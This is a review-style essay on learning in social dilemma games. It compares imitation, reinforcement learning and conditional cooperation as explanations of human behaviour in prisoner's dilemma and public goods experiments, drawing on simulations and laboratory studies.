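Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, found that whether selection removes noise from learning depends on the game. Their players learn by introspection, and offspring inherit β, which sets how accurately a player responds to payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, β rises without limit and players end up defecting. In many snowdrift games, β stops rising at a moderate value, so learning stays noisy.

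In one of their examples, a player earns 1.5 by defecting against a cooperator, 1 from mutual cooperation, 0.1 by cooperating with a defector and 0 from mutual defection. The average payoffs are:

| | Partner has β = 2 | Partner has β = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player has β = 2** | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| **Player has β = 16** | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Against a precise partner, the noisy player does slightly better. When only the noisy player cooperates, it earns just 0.1 and stops cooperating with probability 0.45, compared with 0.17 for the precise player in the same position. Once it stops, both earn nothing, and the precise player is more likely than the noisy one to start cooperating. The noisy player therefore gets the better role more often.

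*Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024) combines selection with individual learning among Q-learning agents in public goods games. An agent's offspring inherit its temperature τ, which sets how much it explores. In the simulations, agents learn while others die and reproduce. An agent that dies with probability 0.01 each round has 100 rounds to learn on average. In a second model, learning finishes before selection acts.

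In the second model, selection raises the temperature, lowers it or leads to a value in between, depending on how the pot grows with each contribution. In groups of three where everyone receives 10 if all contribute, selection favours a higher temperature, and so more exploration, once the reward for two contributions is high enough.

The reason is probably similar to that in the snowdrift case. Suppose that one contribution gives everyone 4.5, two give 9.5 and three give 10, and that each contributor gives up 1. A third contributor would give up 1 to gain 0.5, so each agent does best when the other two contribute and it does not. An agent that explores more contributes less reliably, and the others learn to make up for it.

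### Where the replicator equation fits

In Tanabe and Masuda's model and the model by McAvoy and colleagues, players choose whether to cooperate in each round by learning from their own games, with memory and mistakes. The Fermi rule in the first model and the replicator equation in the second determine only which ways of learning become more common. The replicator equation can therefore be a good model of how learning rules spread even where it is a poor model of how players choose their actions.

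This works best if learning is much faster than the spread of rules, so that each rule has a settled average payoff. The donation game table shows that the same two rules give opposite results after 10 learning steps and after 100. Where agents need a million rounds to learn to cooperate, as some Q-learners do, selection may act long before their payoffs settle.

The rules must also be able to pass from one individual to another. Genes or upbringing could transmit them. Copying them is harder, because people can see what others do but not how they came to do it. A person who copies a successful neighbour may pick up the neighbour's latest action instead of the neighbour's way of learning, and the Fermi rule then applies in its original form.

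Selection among strategies can also happen within one individual. Geng and colleagues simulated agents that learn to choose among whole strategies for a repeated game, judging each by its long-run payoff. The agents moved from constant defection to tit-for-tat, then to generous tit-for-tat. After that they cycled among several strategies, but cooperation stayed close to 100 per cent.

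## Do people copy better-off neighbours or learn from their own payoffs?

In the models so far, the modeller decided whether players copy others or learn from their own payoffs. Researchers studying people have to infer this from their choices, which is difficult because copying and learning both usually lead to defection. Several teams have paid volunteers to play social dilemmas on networks or in small groups, and have compared their choices with theorists' rules.

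### An experiment on a grid

*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment that closely followed the standard simulations. In it, 400 first-year biology students in Germany played the prisoner's dilemma in groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a 4 × 4 grid whose opposite edges joined up, so that everyone had four neighbours. Players chose one action per round and played it against all four. From each neighbour, a player earned 30 cents if both cooperated, 10 if both defected, 40 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing for cooperating with a defector.

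After each round, the players saw their own decision and payoff and those of their four neighbours, which is all the information the Fermi rule requires.

In 15 of the groups, players kept the same neighbours throughout. In the other 10, the computer reshuffled everyone's position after every round. Cooperators can form lasting clusters only if neighbours stay the same, so models of copying predict more cooperation in the fixed groups. But cooperation started at 70.0 per cent in the fixed groups and 70.6 per cent in the reshuffled ones, and fell similarly in both. The researchers found no stable clusters.

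Players in the fixed groups made 5,760 decisions to keep or change an action. At first, 62 per cent of decisions fitted a rule called "imitate the best", under which players always take the action of whoever earned most in their neighbourhood, themselves included. By the end, about 85 per cent fitted the rule.

Players also changed their behaviour when they had nobody different to copy. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, though there were only 45 such cases. Defectors whose neighbours all defected switched to cooperation in 25 per cent of 1,400 cases. Models of copying usually have a much lower rate of such spontaneous changes.

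When neighbours did behave differently, players were more likely to switch if the other action had earned more. Fitting the Fermi rule to these decisions gave β = 1.20. If the fit used payoffs in euros, a player would have a 0.65 probability of copying a neighbour who had earned 50 cents more, and a 0.35 probability of copying one who had earned 50 cents less.

A single β did not describe everyone well, because defectors were more reluctant to change. Traulsen and colleagues fitted separate curves for cooperators and defectors. Under these curves, at equal payoffs, a cooperator would switch 53 per cent of the time and a defector 31 per cent, whereas the Fermi rule gives 50 per cent for both.

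### Why a match with imitation is weak evidence

Zheng and colleagues cite the 62 per cent as evidence that people imitate, but that figure includes every choice an imitator would also have made, whatever the player's reason.

With only two actions, a player who chooses at random will match the imitate-the-best rule half the time. Traulsen and colleagues therefore simulated players who sometimes choose at random and otherwise imitate the best. To fit the early rounds, these players had to choose at random 76 per cent of the time, so 38 per cent of all choices matched the rule by luck and only 24 per cent were imitation. The simulation reproduced the decline in cooperation, and the decline was almost the same whether or not neighbours were fixed.

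The count also includes players who did not change their action. About 1,050 of the matches come from defectors who kept defecting among other defectors, where there was no other action to copy.

The payoffs make the problem worse. A defector in this game earns 40 cents more than a cooperator with the same number of cooperating neighbours, and each extra cooperating neighbour is worth 30 cents. A cooperator earns more than a neighbouring defector only if it has at least two more cooperating neighbours. Defection is therefore usually the best-paid action in a neighbourhood, and anyone who defects for any reason appears to be imitating. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* gives this explanation for a match of about 75 per cent in its own data.

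If defection is the best-paid action in 90 per cent of rounds, someone who never looks at the display and cooperates at random a quarter of the time will match the rule in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 per cent of rounds.

Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, used data from three experiments to test whether people whose choices match their best-paid neighbour's action are copying it. Between 63 and 76 per cent of choices matched. The researchers then randomly rearranged people on the grid 1,000 times, keeping each person's sequence of choices. People in the shuffled data could not have been copying their new neighbours, yet the number of matches was similar.

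The test shows that the match rate can't distinguish a population of imitators from one in which people ignore each other's payoffs, so some people may still have imitated.

### Larger networks

The three experiments differed in size and payoffs:

| | Plön | Madrid | Zaragoza |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on one grid | 16 (15 groups) | 169 | 625 |
| Neighbours | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Rounds | 25 | 47 | more than 50 |
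| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 10, 7, 0, 0 | 10, 7, 0, 0 |

The column headed "Plön" gives the payoffs in the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, in units of 10 cents. In the other two experiments, a player who meets a defector earns nothing whether they cooperate or defect, so cooperating costs less. In all three, cooperation started at 55 to 70 per cent and fell to 15 to 35 per cent.

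Clusters might need more space than a 4 × 4 grid provides, but the larger experiments also failed to produce the cooperation that models of copying predict. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* reports simulations of imitate-the-best players with the same grid size and payoffs as the Madrid experiment. The simulations ended with either no cooperation or nearly full cooperation, depending on the starting positions, and never at the level people reached.

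*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) describes the Zaragoza experiment, in which 625 people played on the grid and another 604 played on a network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Models of copying predict that such a network will be especially good for cooperation.

Cooperation fell from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent on both networks, along almost identical curves. People with many neighbours did not cooperate significantly more or less than people with few. In simulations, hubs tend to cooperate when players copy and to defect when players use Q-learning, so this result supports neither model. But the test was weak, because the network had few hubs.

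Participants in the Zaragoza experiment could see each neighbour's payoff, but the largest payoff difference in their neighbourhood didn't predict what they did next. Their neighbours' previous actions were a better predictor.

The experiments may have been too short. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on the work of Traulsen and colleagues, says only that exploratory behaviour prevents cooperation between neighbours "over experimentally accessible time spans". Clusters of cooperators might still form over thousands of rounds, but an experiment with paid volunteers can't easily test this.

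### Conditional and moody conditional cooperation

Conditional cooperators cooperate more when more of the others have just cooperated. In Zaragoza, people did this only if they had cooperated themselves in the previous round. After defecting, they were less likely to cooperate, and having more cooperating neighbours made little difference or slightly reduced cooperation. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

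Part of the pattern known as moody conditional cooperation can appear even if defecting doesn't put people in an uncooperative mood. Suppose half the players cooperate 80 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent, whatever anyone else does. Most of the people who cooperated in the last round belong to the more cooperative half, so they have a 68 per cent chance of cooperating in the next round, compared with 32 per cent for those who defected.

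Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that people did vary this much, with some almost never cooperating and others almost always. But these differences do not explain why those who had cooperated responded to their neighbours. When the researchers moved people's choices to random positions on the network, this response disappeared, while the gap between those who had just cooperated and those who had just defected remained.

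A mix of moody conditional cooperators, steady cooperators and steady defectors would explain why the network didn't matter. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) showed with a model that such a mix cooperates equally often on very different networks and when everyone interacts with everyone. The model assumes moody conditional cooperation rather than explaining where it comes from.

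### Hiding what the neighbours earned

A direct way to test whether people copy better-off neighbours is to hide what the neighbours earn. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, did this with 144 people, mostly students in Brussels, who played 50 rounds in groups of 16 on a 4 × 4 grid. Five groups saw what each neighbour had done and earned, while the other four saw only what each neighbour had done.

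Cooperation fell from about 50 per cent to about 30 per cent in both versions, and overall cooperation and earnings did not differ significantly. A difference did appear in how people switched. The fitted model gives these probabilities of changing action:

| | Neighbours' earnings hidden | Neighbours' earnings shown |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour earned the same | 29% | 29% |
| Neighbour earned 10 points more | 35% | 44% |

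The payoffs in this game were 6, 5, 1 and 0 for each neighbour, so a lead of 10 points was large but possible.

The increase from 29 to 35 per cent can't come from players seeing a neighbour's earnings and deciding to copy that neighbour. A likely explanation is that players who earned little were dissatisfied, and a low payoff usually means a large gap between the player's payoff and the neighbour's. Showing the earnings added a further 9 points.

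Grujić and Lenaerts interpret this effect as imitation, but point out that seeing someone else earn more may have provoked an emotional response instead. Some caution is also warranted because the analysis treats the roughly 7,000 decisions as independent, although they came from 144 people in only nine groups, whose members influenced one another.

Earlier results were mixed. Grujić and Lenaerts report that Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007) found no difference between showing people each neighbour's payoff and showing them the average payoff for each action. But both versions showed people how well others did, so both allowed copying.

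### Learning from one's own payoffs

Players who look only at their own payoffs can also produce conditional cooperation. The usual model is Bush–Mosteller learning, a family of rules from the 1950s that includes Cross learning. The learner cooperates with probability x and has an aspiration level A. A payoff above A makes it more likely to repeat its last action, and a payoff below A makes it less likely.

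In the version that Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) used in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, the learner first calculates a stimulus s, which lies between −1 and 1:

s = tanh(sensitivity × (payoff − A))

It then revises x:

| Last action | Satisfied (s above 0) | Dissatisfied (s below 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | new x = x + (1 − x)s | new x = x + xs |
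| Defected | new x = x − xs | new x = x − (1 − x)s |

Here the player's probability of cooperating moves up or down gradually, whereas under aspiration dynamics a player holds one action and decides whether to switch.

Suppose that x = 0.5, A = 0.5 and the sensitivity is 0.4. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the learner earns the average over four neighbours. If the learner cooperates and two neighbours do too, it earns 1.5. The stimulus is tanh(0.4 × 1) = 0.38, so x rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.69. Other outcomes give:

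| Neighbours who cooperated | New x if the learner cooperated | New x if the learner defected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Two | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Four | 0.88 | 0.03 |

After cooperating, the learner cooperates more when more of its neighbours did, but after defecting it does not. This pattern resembles moody conditional cooperation, but the learner responds only to its own payoff, not to its neighbours' actions. Its payoff is higher when more neighbours cooperate.

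Ezaki and colleagues simulated 100 such learners on a grid for 25 rounds. The learners did the opposite of what they had chosen, by mistake, 20 per cent of the time. Conditional and moody conditional cooperation both appeared if A was between 0 and 1 and the sensitivity was not too low. The same patterns appeared on a random network, in groups of five where everyone played everyone, and when up to half the players always defected.

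With A = 2, the model contradicts the experiments, in which people are more likely to cooperate after cooperating than after defecting. In the model, a learner that starts at x = 0.5 and whose neighbours all defect will next cooperate with probability 0.17 if it has just cooperated and 0.69 if it has just defected.

### Which update rules reproduce the experiments?

*Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, by Cimini and Sánchez, takes a different approach. Each of its 1,000 simulated players follows a moody rule from the start. After defecting, a player cooperates with probability q. After cooperating, the player cooperates again with probability r + p × (the share of neighbours who cooperated). Cimini and Sánchez then let the players revise q, p and r after every round, and compared the results of different update rules with the experiments:

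| How players revise their rule | What happened |
|---|---|
| Copying others on the basis of payoffs, including the Fermi rule | Cooperation usually depended on the network and often died out |
| Copying a random neighbour | Cooperation stayed near its starting level |
| Moving towards the best reply to the neighbours' last actions | Everyone defected |
| Bush–Mosteller learning, with A between P and R | About 30% cooperated, on every network |

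In most simulations, copying also left only one set of values for q, p and r, and this set differed between simulations. Under reinforcement learning, many sets survived, with values close to those that describe people in the experiments. Cimini and Sánchez conclude that reinforcement learning is the only rule they tried that fits the experiments.

Ezaki and colleagues object that this model has the moody pattern built in. Under its learning rule, p and r soon become equal, so a player who has just cooperated cooperates again with probability p × (1 + the share of neighbours who cooperated). This probability rises with the neighbours' cooperation unless p is zero, in which case everyone defects. The model therefore can't explain why people are moody, although it may still explain how much they cooperate and why the network makes no difference.

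Both studies attribute people's behaviour to reinforcement learning, but their models match the experiments at different aspiration levels (A). Cimini and Sánchez's model matches them when A is between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Ezaki and colleagues' model matches them only when A is lower, between the sucker's payoff and the payoff for mutual defection. Mutual defection therefore dissatisfies a learner in the first model but is acceptable to one in the second.

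### Fitting learning models to individual choices

Three of the four researchers who ran the simulations by Ezaki and colleagues then tested learning models on people. For *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (2017), Horita, Takezawa and colleagues had 200 Japanese students play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Half the students kept the same partners throughout each game, while the other half were reshuffled into new groups after every round.

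In the prisoner's dilemma, each player received 25 yen per round and could give up 15 so that each of the three others got 10. In the public goods game, players could contribute any part of their 25 yen, and r was 1.6. The researchers fitted four models to the choices:

- conditional cooperation, which uses only what the others did last round;
- moody conditional cooperation, which also uses the player's own last action;
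- Bush–Mosteller learning; and
- Roth–Erev learning, which keeps a running score for each action and favours the one with the higher score.

They compared the models by the Akaike information criterion, a score that improves with a model's fit and worsens with each free parameter. Lower scores are better, and only scores in the same row can be compared:

| | Conditional | Moody | Bush–Mosteller | Roth–Erev |
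|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, same partners | 2,423 | 2,037 | 1,901 | **1,899** |
| Prisoner's dilemma, reshuffled | 2,279 | 1,869 | **1,522** | 1,611 |
| Public goods, same partners | 1,316 | **715** | 820 | 745 |
| Public goods, reshuffled | 757 | −160 | −218 | **−222** |

Learning models fit best in three of the four cases, and moody conditional cooperation fit best in the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, Roth–Erev learning had two free parameters and Bush–Mosteller three, while moody conditional cooperation had four, so the learning models' advantage did not come from extra flexibility.

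No model predicted individual choices very accurately. In the prisoner's dilemma played with the same partners, the average squared error was 0.16 for the two learning models and 0.18 for moody conditional cooperation. A model that always predicted a 50% chance of cooperation would have an error of 0.25.

Horita and colleagues found that learning explains the choices about as well as moody conditional cooperation does. They did not include a model in which people copy whoever earned most, although the screen showed everyone's earnings, so their results don't show that learning explains the choices better than copying does.

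#### What the fitted learner is like

The fitted aspiration level was below the lowest possible payoff in both games. According to the model, people were therefore satisfied with every outcome and became more likely to repeat whatever they had done. A higher payoff only made the increase larger.

The Bush–Mosteller model that best fits these students is therefore close to Cross learning, the rule behind the replicator equation. In Cross learning, no payoff, however disappointing, makes a player less likely to repeat an action.

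The model may also fit well because people are consistent. A learner that is always satisfied tends to repeat itself, so the model will fit people who habitually cooperate or defect well, even if their payoffs have little effect on them. The learning models can pick up such habits more easily than the two conditional models because they use a person's whole history rather than only the last round. Comparing the learning models with one that gives each person a fixed tendency to cooperate would show how much the payoffs improve the fit.

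Moodiness also took a different form in this experiment. People who had cooperated were again more likely to cooperate than people who had defected, but when partners stayed the same, both cooperators and defectors responded positively to others' cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma with reshuffled groups, people did not respond to it. Horita and colleagues suggest that this is because people can't reciprocate with partners they won't meet again. Reciprocity also explains why cooperation was higher when partners stayed the same.

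### Why contributions to public goods decline

In public goods games, people usually contribute a fair amount at first and less as the rounds go on. Researchers have two main explanations, both of which involve learning:

- People begin by misunderstanding the game or being unsure of it, and learn from their payoffs that contributing costs them money.
- People want to contribute if others do, and learn that others contribute less than they had hoped.

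In *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015) compared these explanations by varying how much information players had. A learning rule in which players try to raise their own income explained individual behaviour best. When the researchers made the consequences of contributing clearer, conditional cooperation disappeared. They conclude that any social preferences people have in these games are more antisocial than prosocial.

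This result challenges the usual interpretation of conditional cooperation. If people contributed because they cared about fairness, a clearer explanation of the payoffs should not have stopped them from matching others' contributions. But someone who doesn't understand the game might treat others' contributions as a hint about what to do.

People have no reason to be fair to a computer that contributes at random, or to hope that it will cooperate, so playing with computers is another way to test whether people learn from their own payoffs. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* found strong evidence that people learn to increase their income in groups with such partners. They did so in groups as large as 12, and also when each unit contributed returned 0.8 to the contributor, so that a wrong decision cost little.

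The smaller this cost is, the more easily other players' choices can hide it. In the game that Horita and colleagues used, each yen contributed returns 0.4 yen to every player, so contributing 10 yen costs a player 6. If the other three together contribute 15 yen more than in the previous round, they add 6 yen to the player's payoff, and a player who also raised their own contribution by 10 yen would see no change in income. At a return of 0.8, contributing 10 yen costs only 2, and an increase of 2.5 yen from the others would hide it.

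If people learn from their own payoffs, contributions should therefore fall faster when the cost of contributing is easier to notice. Burton-Chellew and West tested this on 237 published games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*. According to a 2024 paper, *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, they found that people learned to defect faster when it was easier to learn that defection pays best.

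Supporters of conditional cooperation have reasons to doubt that confusion is the whole explanation. *The stability of conditional cooperation* (2020) notes that contributions rarely disappear altogether, even after many rounds, and that the best choice for a selfish player, contributing nothing, is very simple. Social preferences could explain why some people go on contributing, but so could exploration, since a Q-learning agent with a fixed ε or τ never stops trying out cooperation.

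Researchers also disagree about the form of the learning rule. Burton-Chellew and colleagues favour a version of directional learning, in which players who raise their contribution raise it again if they earned more and lower it if they earned less. When Horita and colleagues fitted directional learning to their own public goods data, it did worse than all four of their other models. They think differences in statistical methods explain most of the disagreement.

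### Why it is hard to tell the models apart

Several quite different models reproduce the decline in cooperation on networks:

- Traulsen and colleagues combine random choices with imitation of the best-paid neighbour.
- Cimini and Sánchez use reinforcement learning with a moody rule, and Ezaki and colleagues use it without one.
- *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the Zaragoza data with players who weigh their own gain against doing what others do.

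Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues (2014) suggest in *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation* that even moody conditional cooperation could come from copying, if people sometimes imitate the neighbour with the highest payoff and sometimes a random one.

The average curve starts at around 60 per cent, falls for some rounds and levels off at around 30 per cent. Three numbers describe most of it, so a model with two or three adjustable parameters can usually match them.

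Individual choices contain more information, but in the prisoner's dilemma it is still hard to distinguish conditional cooperation from payoff-based learning. In the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, a cooperator earned 30 cents for every neighbour who cooperated, so one who earned 60 cents knew from the payoff alone that two neighbours had cooperated. A conditional cooperator who responds to the neighbours' actions and a learner who responds to the payoff are therefore responding to the same information.

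An experiment could separate payoff learning from conditional cooperation by adding a random bonus to each player's payoff. A learner would be more likely to repeat an action that brought a bonus, while a conditional cooperator who understood the game would ignore the bonus. Each player would also need to play many rounds, since Cimini and Sánchez say their data were too noisy to estimate q, p and r for each person.

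#### What the screen shows

People can copy high earners only if they know who earned a lot. The grid experiments showed participants this after every round. In ordinary life, people usually see what their neighbours do, but often not what they gain from it. Even if people copied high earners in the laboratory, they might not do so outside it.

Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, found that people in a competitive game cooperated less in the long run if they had information about their own payoffs. People started with simple learning rules and later replaced them with better-adapted ones, but those with more payoff information were less likely to switch to rules that favour cooperation. Adding payoffs to the screen may therefore change how people learn as well as what they can copy.

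#### Tests of Q-learning

Few studies have tested Q-learning on people. Of the models above, Roth–Erev learning is the most similar to it because it keeps a score for each action, but it has no states and doesn't account for future payoffs. So even if Roth–Erev or Bush–Mosteller learning fits people's choices well, that isn't evidence that people learn like the far-sighted agents that learn to cooperate in simulations.

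Fitting those agents to people's choices would be difficult. An agent that remembers one round of a two-player game has eight Q-values. In a 25-round experiment, it would update each of them about three times on average and might never update some. The researcher would also have to estimate the learning rate α, the discount factor γ, the amount of exploration and the eight starting values.

People also learn to cooperate much faster than these agents. Grujić, Eke and Cabrales (2012) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of two to five for 100 rounds. In pairs, cooperation fell at first and then rose above 80 per cent. In the simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn, agents that updated after every round needed about a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation. Larger groups of people behaved differently from pairs, which fits the idea that cooperation depends on partners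 responding to each other. Two Q-learners also sustain cooperation this way.

People presumably begin such an experiment already knowing that others may retaliate or return a favour. In a Q-learning model, the starting values would have to represent this knowledge. If researchers choose those values to fit the data, the model may reproduce people's behaviour even if they didn't learn it by trial and error.
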